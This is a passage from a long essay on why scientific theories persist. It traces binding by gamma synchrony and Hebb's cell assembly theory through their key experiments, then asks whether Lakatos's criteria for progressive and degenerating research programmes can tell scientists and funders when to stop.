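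Critics had objected that gamma is too unstable to be useful, because it comes and goes, changes frequency, and often seems to vanish when an animal sees a cluttered scene. Singer answers that standard methods of analysis detect only oscillations that last for many cycles at a steady frequency, and typically use windows of 200 milliseconds to a second. Primates move their eyes about four times a second, so the brain has to do much of its work within a single window. He therefore expects synchrony to come in short bursts, and considers their brevity an advantage.

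This changed the prediction to brief bouts of synchrony that carry information. Singer cites recordings that link such bouts to working memory and to communication between brain areas. In a simulation by Agostina Palmigiano and colleagues, bursts lasting a few cycles controlled the flow of information as effectively as sustained oscillations, and more flexibly. The simulation shows that short bursts could control information flow, but not that the brain uses them to bind features.

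Singer's reply is also less convincing against the curve-tracing experiment. Bursts too short to reveal a steady rhythm would still contain coinciding spikes, which should add a narrow peak to the cross-correlation over many trials. The experiment found only broad peaks. Very rare bursts might have escaped notice, but the theory would then have to explain how they let the monkeys group the curve on nearly every trial.

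Other researchers revised the binding theory to rely on a slower rhythm, alpha oscillations, at 8 to 12 cycles a second. This version predicts that people who see objects normally will have alpha oscillations. Roelfsema points out that some people have no alpha peak in their EEG, the electrical activity measured at the scalp, and that serious binding problems in these people would be hard to miss. This isn't conclusive, because a scalp recording might not detect a local rhythm. But alpha also weakens when a picture appears or a person attends to something, which is when binding should be needed most.

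### Gamma as a by-product

Sceptics think gamma oscillations may have no function. When excitatory neurons become active, they drive inhibitory neurons, which then suppress them until the inhibition fades and the cycle starts again. Singer accepts that this cycle can produce gamma. Merker (2016), in *Cortical Gamma Oscillations*, argues that there may be nothing more to explain. Active cortex has to balance excitation with inhibition, so gamma will accompany attention, memory or anything else that activates cortex. He compares gamma to the blood-oxygen signal in brain scans, which also rises and falls with mental activity but doesn't carry it out.

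Gamma varies across stimuli and species, which gives this view some support. Han and colleagues report that gamma in macaques is stronger for black surfaces than for white ones, while in mice a gamma rhythm appears in light but not in darkness. The mouse rhythm begins before signals reach the cortex, whereas the macaque rhythm seems to arise within it. If gamma were essential to perception, one might expect evolution to have preserved it more consistently across species. Roelfsema adds that stripes and red surfaces produce unusually strong gamma, but he knows of no evidence that people perceive them in any special way.

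Merker's argument explains the correlations without assuming that the rhythm has a function, but it can't rule one out, because other neurons could still use a rhythm that arose as a side effect. Han and colleagues, who review both sides, conclude that gamma rhythms are still a mystery.

### Who changed their minds

Roelfsema's change of view is the clearest. In 1997 he and Singer published both the rivalry study and a review of neuronal assemblies with their colleagues. He also led a study of cats that had learned to respond to a change in a picture, which found that the visual and motor areas they would need synchronised before the picture appeared. Singer still cites this study as evidence that synchrony helps brain areas work together. Roelfsema later found that monkeys traced curves without gamma synchrony, and by 2023 he had concluded that oscillations and synchrony "are unrelated to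 binding". By then he had spent years developing the firing-rate account, which he adopted in place of the synchrony theory.

Francis Crick, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, and the neuroscientist Christof Koch had given the theory some of its most prominent support. *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness* (Crick and Koch, 1990) proposed that attention binds the neurons that represent an object by making them oscillate together, probably at 40 to 70 cycles a second. The oscillations would then activate working memory, and the person would become aware of the object.

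Thirteen years later, Crick and Koch (2003) no longer treated synchrony as the mechanism of binding, though they still gave it a possible role. They describe consciousness in terms of competing "coalitions" of neurons that support one another. Synchronised firing is one of several candidates they give for what distinguishes the activity that becomes conscious, along with sustained high firing rates, bursts of spikes, and the activity of special types of neuron. According to *Understanding MindBrain*, their view is that synchrony may help a new coalition compete, but may not be needed once the coalition has reached consciousness. The features of an object are bound simply because the neurons representing them belong to the same coalition.

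### The 2026 texture experiment

Karimian, Roberts and colleagues have since revived the original question in an eLife study, *Principles of gamma synchrony predict figure–ground perception in texture stimuli*. They begin with two facts that critics had used against the theory. Gamma frequency depends on the stimulus, especially its contrast, and gamma synchrony fades with distance. They argue that grouping by synchrony needs both, because these properties stop dissimilar or distant elements from joining the same group.

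The argument comes from the theory of weakly coupled oscillators. Singer recounts that Christiaan Huygens noticed the basic effect in 1665, when pendulum clocks fixed to the same timber fell into step. Suppose two oscillators have natural frequencies ω₁ and ω₂, and each pulls the other towards its own timing with strength K. If θ₁ and θ₂ are their positions in the cycle, then in the simplest case

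dθ₁/dt = ω₁ + K sin(θ₂ − θ₁)

dθ₂/dt = ω₂ + K sin(θ₁ − θ₂)

Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the phase gap, φ = θ₁ − θ₂, changes at the rate (ω₁ − ω₂) − 2K sin φ. A sine always lies between −1 and 1, so the gap can settle at a fixed value only if |ω₁ − ω₂| ≤ 2K. The more the natural frequencies differ, the stronger the coupling has to be. On a graph of frequency difference against coupling strength, the combinations that allow synchrony form a triangle called an Arnold tongue.

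In V1, higher contrast produces faster gamma, and neurons farther apart have weaker connections. In 2017, Lowet and colleagues recorded from macaques and found that gamma synchrony changed as the theory predicted when they varied contrast and distance. Karimian and colleagues later asked whether human perception also follows the theory.

Eight volunteers looked at a screen full of small striped rings of varying contrast. In one quarter of the screen, the rings inside a rectangle varied less in contrast than the rest, although their average contrast was the same. While looking at a central point, the volunteers reported whether the rectangle was horizontal or vertical. Each volunteer completed nine sessions of 750 trials, with 30 trials per session for each combination of five levels of contrast variation and five spacings between rings. The rectangle stayed in the same quarter of the screen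 for the first eight sessions and moved to the opposite quarter for the ninth.

Both variables had the predicted effect. Increasing contrast variation by one standard deviation lowered the odds of a correct answer by about 44%, and the same increase in spacing lowered them by 23%. Accuracy reached 75% only in a roughly triangular region of the graph, like an Arnold tongue.

The team then ran the same textures through a model of V1 made of coupled oscillators. They took the strength of the coupling and its decline with distance from the macaque recordings, without adjusting either to fit the volunteers' answers. When the model's synchrony was one standard deviation higher, the odds that volunteers would answer correctly were more than twice as high. This is better evidence than a model tuned to the volunteers' answers could provide.

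The model also learned between sessions by strengthening connections between oscillators that had synchronised, with more weight given to trials on which a correct answer was likely. The team set the learning parameters using the first two sessions of seven volunteers, then predicted the eighth volunteer's performance in sessions three to eight, and repeated this for each volunteer. On two measures, the model's fit was 89% and 79% of the best that differences between volunteers would allow. When the rectangle moved, performance fell back to about its level in the second session, as expected if learning had changed local connections. The researchers had also predicted that training would reduce the effect of wide spacing, but the change was negligible. They suggest that volunteers could not see the rectangle above a certain level of contrast variation, and that this hid the improvement.

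They also compared synchrony with two simple measures of firing rate from the same model. Synchrony predicted the answers better than the difference in rate between figure and background, but by only about 1.4 standard errors. Neither measure represents Roelfsema's theory, because the model has no attention. The model also uses each oscillator's frequency as a stand-in for firing rate.

The study's main weakness is that nobody recorded the volunteers' brain activity. eLife's editors and reviewers rated the findings "valuable", the fourth-highest of five grades of importance, and the evidence "convincing", the third-highest of six grades of strength. They noted that the paper has no recordings directly linking gamma to this task. One reviewer objected that a figure should be easier to see when its elements are similar and close together, whatever the neurons are doing. In reply, Karimian and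 colleagues conceded that synchrony in their model follows so closely from the stimulus that the behavioural data cannot separate the two. They changed the title and softened their claims. The second reviewer thought the revised paper offered a good way to predict behaviour from the stimulus, but added that "it is not a demonstration of mechanism".

The experiment weakens the objection that a useful grouping signal could not depend on contrast and distance. It also gives researchers a quantitative prediction, which the paper proposes testing by recording from animals doing the same task. But it does not explain how monkeys traced curves without gamma synchrony. It also does not show how synchrony could bind an object centimetres wide in V1, join features processed in different areas, or affect the neurons that would have to detect it. It supports a claim about grouping nearby, similar elements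 of a texture, which is much narrower than the claim that made the theory famous.

### Documented reasons and guesses about motives

The theory survived partly because the early data were ambiguous and later experiments did not all agree. As late as 2016, Vinck and Bosman wrote that some studies had found synchrony specific to objects and others had not. A researcher who gave the positive studies more weight had reason to continue, although the most direct tests were negative.

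The choice of measurement also helped the theory survive. The natural test of binding by synchrony is to record spikes from pairs of neurons. Roelfsema reports that researchers looking for synchrony between areas often used field potentials in at least one area, because these made synchrony easier to detect, and that few studies compared spikes in one area with spikes in another. This matters a lot if Schneider and colleagues are right about where coherence comes from. Even Singer warns that researchers often mistake a general rise in high-frequency activity for a gamma oscillation.

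Causal tests were also slow to arrive. *A neural circuit for gamma-band coherence across the retinotopic map* explains that nobody knew which cells and circuits produced gamma coherence over long distances, which held back experiments on how disrupting that coherence would affect perception.

The central claim was also flexible. After a negative result for gamma in V1, supporters could still propose another area, a slower rhythm, shorter bursts or a different function. Each was a reasonable possibility, and some led to useful experiments. But no single experiment could refute the theory unless supporters said beforehand which area, rhythm and measure would decide the matter. Before paying for the next round of work on an alignment agenda, a funder could likewise ask its supporters which experiment and measure would decide its central claim.

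The scientific papers do not establish that supporters held on to synchrony because they had built careers on it. Singer has published a detailed argument for continuing, and someone with nothing at stake could find it persuasive. Roelfsema had also invested years in the theory, and he left it, but he had seen the contrary result in his own laboratory and had another theory to work on. We cannot tell from his case which of these led him to leave.

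## How did the cell assembly theory last for decades before it could be tested?

In 1949 the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb published *The Organization of Behavior*, a theory of how groups of neurons produce perception and thought. No laboratory could watch such a group form in a living brain until more than sixty years later. *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior* (Brown, 2020) uses Hebb's letters to show that Karl Lashley, his former supervisor, advised him in the 1930s against publishing a paper on synapses without experimental data. When Hebb later invited Lashley to co-author *The Organization of Behavior*, Lashley declined and told him that the theory was too vague to have any value.

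### From two neurons to a train of thought

Hebb started with the synapse, the junction through which one neuron influences another. He proposed that if neuron A repeatedly helps to fire neuron B, some growth or chemical change makes A better at firing B. He later called this a more precise statement of a widely held idea. His proposal is stricter than the slogan "neurons that fire together wire together", because A has to help fire B.

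The second step explains how neurons form groups. The anatomist Rafael Lorente de Nó had shown that the cortex is full of closed loops, in which activity can travel back to where it started. *The influence of Cajal and Lorente de Nó* treats Hebb's use of these loops as the most important part of the theory's development, because they explained how the brain could keep a stimulus active after it had ended. For example, looking at the corner of a triangle might activate a scattered set of neurons, some of which excite one another around such loops. Each time the person looks at the corner, these neurons help one another fire, so their connections strengthen. Eventually, activity in some of them is enough to activate the rest. Hebb called the resulting group a cell assembly.

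Hebb estimated that activity might often circulate in an assembly for half a second or a second without input (quoted in Yuxi Liu, 2024, *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks*). That would bridge a short gap between a stimulus and a response, and give the synapses more time to change.

In the third step, one assembly activates another. Hebb called a series of these activations a phase sequence, and thought it was the physical basis of a train of thought. Since an assembly can be active without its usual stimulus, a person can think of a triangle when none is in view.

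Hebb had evidence for loops of neurons and for some of the behaviour he wanted to explain, such as the slow learning of rats reared in the dark. But nobody had observed a synapse strengthening in the way he described. Nor could anybody tell which neurons belonged to an assembly, or follow activity from one assembly to the next.

### A test without a brain

Computers let researchers check whether assemblies would form if individual neurons behaved as Hebb proposed. John Holland, then a young researcher at IBM, said in *An Interview with John Holland* that the work began after the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider lectured there on Hebb's theory. Holland and his manager, Nathaniel Rochester, visited Hebb in Montreal at least six or seven times while they developed their models. Rochester justified the computer time to the laboratory's director by saying that such unusual programs tested IBM's new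 machine thoroughly.

At a symposium in 1955, Rochester explained what the simulation could establish (Cordeschi, 2007, *AI Turns Fifty*). Hebb had started from an assumption about how neurons behave, inferred that they would form assemblies, and inferred from the assemblies how people and animals would behave. The simulation tested the first inference. If assemblies formed, that would support the theory but wouldn't prove that real brains work that way. If they didn't, the theory might have to change.

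The simulated neurons that were active together did not organise themselves into assemblies under Hebb's rule. Instead, all the neurons became active, whatever the input. A network in that state can't represent anything, because a triangle and a square produce the same activity. Holland later described the failure to his student Robert French, who recounts it in *Reflections on Connectionist Modeling* (French, 2023).

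Peter Milner, a student of Hebb's, worked out why. *The Cell Assembly* (Milner, 1957) compares the cortex to a nuclear reactor. Let *m* be the average number of other neurons that each firing neuron sets off. Activity stays level if *m* is exactly 1, grows if *m* is larger and dies away if it is smaller. In a reactor, the equivalent number falls slightly as activity rises, which keeps the reaction stable. In Hebb's network, *m* rises with activity, because a neuron fires more readily when many inputs reach it at once. If *m* drifts up to 1.001, more neurons fire, which raises *m* further, until every neuron is firing as fast as it can. A small drop below 1 leads to silence in the same way. The network therefore has only two stable states, which Milner called "full on" and "full off", and neither is an assembly.

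He added inhibitory neurons. Whenever a neuron fires, it also activates nearby inhibitory neurons, which make its neighbours less likely to fire. In Milner's example, each neuron could set off ten others if nothing stopped it. Activity spreads until inhibition blocks nine impulses out of ten, at which point *m* = 10 × 0.1 = 1. Inhibition blocks a larger share of impulses when more neurons fire and a smaller share when fewer do, so activity returns to this level after it rises or falls.

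Milner also needed the activity to stay within one group of cells for a time. He assumed that a firing cell inhibits its neighbours more than itself, so active cells keep their advantage until they tire and another group takes over.

Milner then dealt with a problem in Hebb's account of association, which was that two assemblies might merge into one if the connections between them were strengthened. He proposed that the first assembly leaves some other cells easier to fire for many seconds. If a second assembly regularly becomes active during that time, some of those cells join it. The first assembly can later use them to set off the second without merging with it.

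Rochester's team was using Milner's revision before he published it. Cordeschi describes a network of 63 neurons, each connected to about eight others, which gave better results, and a later network of 512 neurons. Rochester, Holland and colleagues (1956) reported in *Tests on a cell assembly theory of the action of the brain* that assemblies formed, grew and split, but that they "do not yet act just as the theory requires". French remembers hearing a stronger claim, that the revised model worked exactly as Hebb had predicted.

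The simulation showed that the theory needed inhibition, and physiologists had separate evidence that inhibition existed. Without that evidence, inhibition would have been a weak repair whose only merit was to rescue the model. French suggests that the simulation prompted neuroscientists to look for inhibitory connections, but the dates make this doubtful. Milner cited work on inhibition that the physiologist John Eccles had published by 1953. Hebb had drawn a mechanism for inhibition in a student essay of 1934. He left it out of the book because many physiologists rejected the idea, and later said he had been "afraid to postulate" it.

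Milner could only assume that the strengths of excitation and inhibition in a real cortex fell within the range his model needed, and several of his other mechanisms were guesses. He wrote that further research would have to determine whether the design resembled anything in an animal.

### The long wait

In 1959 Hebb wrote that he had discouraged his students from designing experiments as narrow tests of his theory, because this would limit them too much. They instead studied how early surroundings affect animals' intelligence and what happens to people deprived of normal sensation. Brown calls this programme productive, but its results could show only that experience shapes the brain, which other theories also allowed. Hebb admitted that the theory was vague and that it was hard to see how anyone could examine a cell assembly experimentally. His main argument for the theory was that it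 had "serious defects, but no real competitor", and had led to a good deal of research.

That was a reasonable case for pursuing the theory but a poor one for believing it. Interest in assemblies soon declined. Holland recalled that after 1956 most artificial intelligence researchers lost interest in learning and turned to programming computers with logic. Kaplan, Sonntag and Chown's *Tracing Recurrent Activity in Cognitive Elements (TRACE)* reports that simulations of assemblies attracted little attention after the IBM study. Physiologists tended to study single neurons and synapses before attempting networks.

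The first step of Hebb's theory became testable before the rest. In 1973 Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo published *Long-lasting potentiation of synaptic transmission in the dentate area of the anaesthetized rabbit*. They sent bursts of electrical pulses along a bundle of fibres leading into the hippocampus, a region needed for forming many kinds of memory. In 15 of 18 rabbits, the neurons at the other end then responded more strongly to single pulses for 30 minutes to 10 hours. Neuroscientists now call this long-term potentiation. The experiment showed that activity could strengthen synapses for long enough to be useful for memory, though the bursts were artificial and the rabbits were not learning anything.

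Observing a whole group took longer. Kaplan and colleagues, who cite work up to 1991, report that researchers had once been limited to recording fewer than fifty neurons at a time but could by then record a few hundred. An assembly might contain thousands, scattered across the cortex, and nobody knew where to look for them. By 2019 Carsen Stringer and colleagues had recorded more than 10,000 neurons at once in the visual cortex of mice.

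Recordings from the hippocampus also provided the first good evidence of something like a phase sequence. In *Internally Generated Cell Assembly Sequences in the Rat Hippocampus* (2008), Eva Pastalkova and colleagues had rats run in a wheel while remembering which way to turn next in a maze. The rats' surroundings did not change as they ran, but different groups of neurons became active one after another. The order depended on which way the rat was about to turn, even when that was the wrong way. The sequences did not appear in tasks that required no memory. This fits Hebb's idea that an internal process can carry activity from one group to the next, but it doesn't show that each group triggers the next through strengthened connections.

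### Switching the cells back on

Recordings alone could not show that a group of neurons produces a memory, since the neurons' activity might only accompany it. Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez and colleagues tested whether one does in *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall* (2012). They engineered mice so that neurons in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, would start making a light-sensitive protein if they became active during a chosen period. An antibiotic in the mice's food kept this labelling off the rest of the time.

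The mice first spent five days getting used to one box, and light pulses into the brain had no effect on them there. The researchers then removed the antibiotic and gave the mice electric shocks in a different box. This labelled the neurons that were active during the experience. The researchers then restored the antibiotic and returned the mice to the harmless first box for twelve-minute sessions, alternating three minutes without light and three minutes with 20 light pulses a second. The mice froze, a sign of fear, more often when the light was on.

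Three control groups make it hard to explain this as a general effect of the light, because mice froze only when it activated cells from the frightening experience. Mice that had received no shocks did not freeze, although a similar proportion of their cells carried the light-sensitive protein. Shocked mice whose labelled cells carried only a fluorescent marker did not freeze either. For the third group, the team labelled cells in a box where nothing unpleasant happened and gave the shocks elsewhere. Shining light on those cells did not cause freezing.

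This is strong evidence that activating a particular group of neurons can bring back what an animal learned, but weaker evidence for Hebb's account of why the group acts as a unit. The light activated the labelled cells directly, so they didn't have to excite one another, and the main neurons of the dentate gyrus have very few direct connections among themselves.

Luis Carrillo-Reid, Rafael Yuste and colleagues came much closer to Hebb's second step in *Imprinting and recalling cortical ensembles* (2016). In the visual cortex of awake mice, they used one laser to see which neurons were active and another to repeatedly stimulate a chosen set of neurons together. Afterwards those neurons tended to become active together spontaneously, and they continued to do so on consecutive days. The new groups did not disrupt existing ones. Stimulating a single neuron sometimes activated the rest of its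 group.

If stimulating neurons together had left no lasting group, or if activating part of the group had failed to reactivate the rest, the result would have counted against Hebb's theory. The same laboratory then tested whether such groups affect behaviour. *Controlling Visually Guided Behavior by Holographic Recalling of Cortical Ensembles* (2019) reports experiments on mice that had learned to respond to one visual pattern and ignore another. Stimulating just two well-chosen neurons activated the group associated with the correct response and improved the mice's performance. With no pattern on the screen, stimulating the two neurons could still make the mice respond as if they had seen the first pattern.

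But a group of neurons can form without stronger connections between them. In a later study of brain slices, *Intrinsic excitability mechanisms of neuronal ensemble formation* (2022), Yuste and his colleagues attributed much of the effect of repeated stimulation to the neurons themselves becoming easier to excite. If that also happens in awake mice, the 2016 experiment is stronger evidence for the behaviour Hebb predicted than for the mechanism he proposed.

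### When almost anything is an assembly

By the time these experiments were possible, researchers were using the word "assembly" for many different things. Kaplan and colleagues, who supported the theory, counted at least three kinds of finding as encouraging: activity that lasted two to four seconds in a piece of cat cortex cut off from the rest of the brain, patterns of electrical activity across a rabbit's olfactory system that differed from one scent to another, and Gray and colleagues' synchronised neurons in cats. *Neural Synchrony and Network Dynamics in Social Interaction* even proposes "hyper-brain" assemblies that span the brains of people who are interacting.

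The objection is that a theory compatible with all of this predicts very little. Neurons are often active together for reasons unrelated to learned connections. Two cells may both respond to vertical lines, or both become more active when the animal runs. Stringer and colleagues found that much of the apparently spontaneous activity in the mouse visual cortex reflected what the animal was doing, such as moving its face. With thousands of neurons and a flexible enough statistical method, a researcher can almost always find some that are correlated.

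Supporters can reply by defining an assembly in a way that lets a test fail to find one. Kenneth Harris, György Buzsáki and colleagues did this in *Organization of cell assemblies in the hippocampus* (2003). They used a rat's position to predict when each neuron in its hippocampus would fire, since many of these neurons respond to places. Then they tested whether adding the other neurons' activity improved the prediction. It should not have if the neurons were merely responding to the same place, but it did, most of all when they considered spikes within 10 to 30 milliseconds of each other.

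This rules out one important common cause, but not every unmeasured one. The stimulation experiments are better evidence against a common cause, because the researchers chose the neurons. When a group that did not exist before the experiment responds as a whole to one of its members firing, that is more than a correlation. Most papers that use the word "assembly" do not meet this standard, so their findings support Hebb's theory much less than their number suggests.

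### What is left of the 1949 theory

Hebb's rule turned out to be one of several by which activity can strengthen synapses. In *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning* (2025), William Wright, Takaki Komiyama and colleagues followed individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice learning a movement. On the branches near the base of a neuron, synapses tended to strengthen if they were active when the neuron fired, as Hebb proposed. On the upper branches, they strengthened if they were active at the same time as neighbouring synapses. When the researchers stopped the neuron from firing, strengthening decreased near the base but continued as before on the upper branches.

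A second result from 2025 fits Hebb's theory less well. In *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus*, Marco Uytiepo, Anton Maximov and colleagues used electron microscopes to reconstruct connections between neurons after learning. Neurons that had been active during the learning had gained connections but, contrary to the slogan, showed no strong preference for connecting with each other. The team studied a pathway that runs from one part of the hippocampus to another, so it does not contain the closed loops Hebb had in mind, but his rule should still have applied there.

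Hebb's claim that part of an assembly can activate the whole has the strongest support, at least in the visual cortex of mice. The idea that assemblies follow one another without outside input has some support from the rats in the wheel. Researchers have clearly dropped only his assumption, made out of caution, that the network has no inhibition. His broadest claim, that assemblies are the units of thought in general, is still unproven, because the best experiments concern simple memories and visual responses in mice. Theorists continue to work on it. *Emergent Assembly-Based Computation in a Model of the Brain* (Dabagia, 2025) builds a mathematical account of computation on assemblies.

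### Why the two theories fared differently

Laboratories could already test the synchrony theory's main prediction, and it failed in the monkeys that traced curves. Some of the theory's other premises could still be true, but that would not make the theory correct.

No one could run an experiment comparable to Hebb's central prediction until 2016, but people could check other parts of his theory separately. The IBM simulation tested whether assemblies followed from his assumptions and revealed a fault. Physiologists established that inhibition, which his theory had left out, was real. Bliss and Lømo showed that synapses could change in roughly the way he needed. None of these results established that the brain contains assemblies, but each line of work could have produced serious evidence against the theory. For example, if synapses did not change with use, experience could not have built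 an assembly as Hebb described.

The idea of an assembly has lasted longer than the proposal that synchronous firing marks the neurons in one. Roelfsema rejects binding by synchrony but still describes the neurons that represent an object as an assembly.

Hebb's theory was still uncertain in 1972, 23 years after it was published. Its support consisted of a partly successful simulation, the discovery of inhibition, and behavioural results that other theories could also explain. A funder could reasonably have dropped it then, since nobody knew how to test its main claim. By contrast, the main claim of binding by synchrony had failed a direct test by 2004.

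## Can Lakatos's criteria tell anyone when to stop?

The philosopher Imre Lakatos tried to work out when scientists may reasonably keep a theory that the evidence seems to contradict. He was responding to Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observation, and that scientists should drop the theory if they make that observation. Lakatos thought this rule would condemn much of the best science. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (Lakatos, 1968), he argued that a refutation shows that something needs revising, but is not enough reason by itself to eliminate the theory. He proposed judging a series of theories, which he called a research programme, by whether its successive changes improved it.

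### Newton's programme

Lakatos's main example was Newtonian physics. Its hard core, the claims that its supporters refuse to give up, consists of Newton's three laws of motion and his law of gravitation. Astronomers can't predict where a planet will appear from these laws alone. They also need assumptions about the masses, positions and speeds of the sun and planets, about other bodies nearby, and about how the atmosphere bends light. These assumptions form the protective belt. If a planet turns up in the wrong place, astronomers can deduce only that at least one of the laws or assumptions is false. Lakatos's "negative heuristic" is the rule that researchers should then change the belt and leave the core alone. The "positive heuristic" is a partly worked-out plan for choosing what to change.

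In the 1840s, for example, Uranus was straying from its calculated path. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams each supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet should be. Astronomers found Neptune close to the predicted place. Le Verrier later proposed another unknown planet, close to the sun, to explain why Mercury's orbit rotates slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers searched for decades without finding it. Both proposals protected Newton's laws in the same way, and nobody could tell which was better until observers looked.

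Lakatos called a research programme progressive if each new version predicts something new and observers confirm some of these predictions. Otherwise, he called it degenerating. Le Verrier predicted two new planets, Neptune and Vulcan, but astronomers found only Neptune. *The methodology of scientific research programmes* (Lakatos, 1978) requires such confirmation only "every now and then".

The collection also describes three ways in which a change can fail. It may predict nothing beyond what the previous version did, it may make new predictions that nobody confirms, or it may be a patch unrelated to the programme's plan. Lakatos took an example of patching from Niels Bohr's early theory of the atom. When a formula for the light given off by molecules turned out to be wrong, Bohr's followers replaced *m*² with *m*(*m* + 1). The new formula fitted the data, but they had no other reason for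 the change.

Lakatos at first counted a fact as new only if it was not already known and no rival programme predicted it. Under this definition, Einstein got no credit for explaining Mercury's orbit, since astronomers had known about the problem for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) calls this result so counterintuitive that it suggests a defect in the criteria. Lakatos later accepted an amendment from his colleague Elie Zahar, under which a known fact can also count as new if no rival predicts it and the programme's hard core was not devised to explain it. Einstein had developed general relativity to solve other problems, so Mercury now counted in its favour. But anyone who applies the amendment has to find out what a theory's inventors were trying to explain, which may be hard.

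### Scoring the synchrony theory

Suppose the hard core of binding by synchrony is the claim that neurons mark features as belonging to one object by firing at the same time. The protective belt then includes assumptions about which brain area does this, at what rhythm, for how long, and how to detect it. Von der Malsburg stated the core claim eight years before the 1989 recordings from cats seemed to confirm it, so the theory was progressive at that point, but its later versions did less well.

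| Change to the theory | New prediction | What researchers found | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slower rhythm, alpha, does the binding | People who see objects normally have alpha oscillations | Some people have no alpha peak in scalp recordings | New, not confirmed |
| Synchrony comes in short bursts (Singer) | Brief bouts of synchrony carry information | Recordings link bouts to working memory and to communication between areas | Some support, but not for binding |
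| Synchrony helps areas communicate (Fries) | Attention raises coherence between visual areas | Several groups found this | New and confirmed, but not about binding |
| Gamma reflects predictability (Vinck and Bosman) | Gamma is weaker where receptive fields are larger, and makes spikes sparser and more informative | Existing evidence supports the claim about receptive fields, but the claim about spikes is open | Partly confirmed, but not about binding |
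| Gamma groups similar, nearby elements (Karimian and colleagues) | People see a figure in a texture less well as contrast varies more and elements are farther apart | Eight volunteers performed as predicted | Confirmed, but nobody recorded their brain activity |

By this scoring, the theory stopped progressing as an account of binding after 2004, when monkeys traced curves without gamma synchrony. It had one prediction confirmed about two decades later, but that prediction came from a much narrower claim. In between, its most successful versions were no longer about binding.

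A supporter could dispute this by choosing a different hard core. If the core is the claim that synchronised spikes have more effect on the neurons that receive them, then Fries kept it and changed only the belt, and his success belongs to the same programme. Lakatos doesn't settle which choice is right. Allan (2016), in *Imre Lakatos*, points out that Lakatos thought historians could reconstruct a core only with hindsight, and that they need clear rules to avoid selecting it arbitrarily, but suggests no such rules. According to the index PhilPapers, Larry Laudan suggested that hard cores can change too. That may be truer to history, but it makes the scoring even less strict. One remedy is to use the core claim that a group stated when it started, because its members could not have chosen that claim to suit later results.

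Another difficulty is that Lakatos gives credit to the programme that predicted a fact first, and not to one that fitted it in afterwards. He gave Copernicus's followers credit for predicting that Venus would show phases like the moon's, but gave none to Tycho Brahe's followers, who explained the phases only later. By this rule Fries keeps his credit for predicting that attention would raise coherence, because Schneider and colleagues offered their rival explanation sixteen years later. But attention would also raise coherence if, as they argue, coherence is merely a by-product of one area sending signals to another. A programme can therefore score well on evidence that does little to show that it is true, as also happened with the 1989 experiment.

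The score for the texture experiment depends on how precisely we describe the prediction. Anybody might expect similar, nearby parts to make a figure easier to see, but few people would have expected performance to follow a model whose settings came from recordings in macaques. Lakatos met the same problem with Bohr. Johann Balmer had found a formula for the lines in hydrogen's spectrum by fitting data, and Bohr later derived the same formula. Lakatos argued that Bohr had predicted more than Balmer observed, because Bohr's version was a claim about energy levels inside the atom. But Lakatos also argued that people could recognise this as a new fact only after Bohr's programme had succeeded elsewhere.

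Even a clearly poor score would not have given Singer an objective reason to stop, because Lakatos thought such a reason comes from a rival that explains the programme's earlier success and then predicts more. The firing-rate theory of binding partly meets this test, since it accounts for the curve-tracing results and has made a successful prediction. However, it does not explain why neurons synchronised more for a long bar, which critics attributed to the wiring of the cortex. A determined supporter could reply that no single rival has yet explained everything. Lakatos's wording allows this defence, but it is weak because one theory need not explain both findings.

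### Feyerabend's dilemma

Some theories have recovered from long periods of apparent failure. If the Earth moves around the sun, nearby stars should shift slightly against more distant ones over the year. Astronomers didn't measure this shift until 1838, nearly three centuries after Copernicus published his theory, because it was too small for earlier instruments. The chemist William Prout proposed in 1815 that the atomic weights of all pure elements were whole numbers. Jean Stas concluded in 1860 that the idea had no foundation, because his careful measurements contradicted it. Chemists later learned that many elements are mixtures of atoms with different weights, which explained most of Stas's results.

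Lakatos's friend Paul Feyerabend gave reasons for such patience in an essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*. Theories can improve, experimenters make mistakes, and the other sciences needed to test a theory may not be advanced enough yet. To judge observations made through a telescope, for example, Copernicus's supporters needed to understand how telescopes and human eyes work. Physicists took about 25 years to explain the results that Dayton Miller got when he repeated a famous experiment on the Earth's motion.

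Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, wanted criteria that people could use when they had to choose, and Feyerabend thought Lakatos's criteria would need a time limit to have any practical force. Lakatos set no limit, so Feyerabend dismissed his standards as "verbal ornaments". If supporters may stay with a degenerating programme as long as they like, the criteria forbid nothing. If scientists and funders have to leave every degenerating programme, they will end some that would have recovered, which is the fault Lakatos found in Popper's rule.

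Lakatos replied that both critics had confused appraising a programme with advising people what to do. A scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, as long as she doesn't deceive herself about the risk. But she must not "deny its poor public record". He wanted everyone to be able to see the scores of competing programmes at all times.

This demand is weaker than a demand to stop. A research group can meet it by publishing what it predicted, what happened, and which of its claims it changed afterwards. Outsiders can check that record, and they can count a refusal to keep one against the group. Singer openly answers the objection that gamma is unstable, but someone checking his record would also want him to acknowledge that the theory has failed its most direct tests as an account of binding.

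But Lakatos went beyond appraisal. He said that journals should refuse papers that only repeat a degenerating programme's position or explain away evidence against it, and that research foundations "should refuse money". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents him as declining to advise grant-givers, which is hard to reconcile with this passage. The difference between appraisal and advice may be real for a scientist with a private income, but a group that depends on grants has to close if its funders follow Lakatos, so a bad appraisal effectively forces it to stop. Lakatos conceded that such decisions require common sense and a possibility of appeal, but funders could still end a programme that would have recovered.

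Alan Musgrave, a former student of Lakatos, tried to defend the criteria in *Method or Madness?* (Musgrave, 1976). In his view, a methodology does give advice, but mainly to the scientific community as a whole. The community should put most of its effort into progressive programmes, though individuals may still work on degenerating ones. This avoids both halves of Feyerabend's dilemma, because a few people can keep a degenerating programme going, but a community that put all its effort into such programmes would be making a mistake. The advice is about how to divide effort among programmes, which is mostly a question for funders. It doesn't help an individual researcher decide whether to be one of the few who stay.

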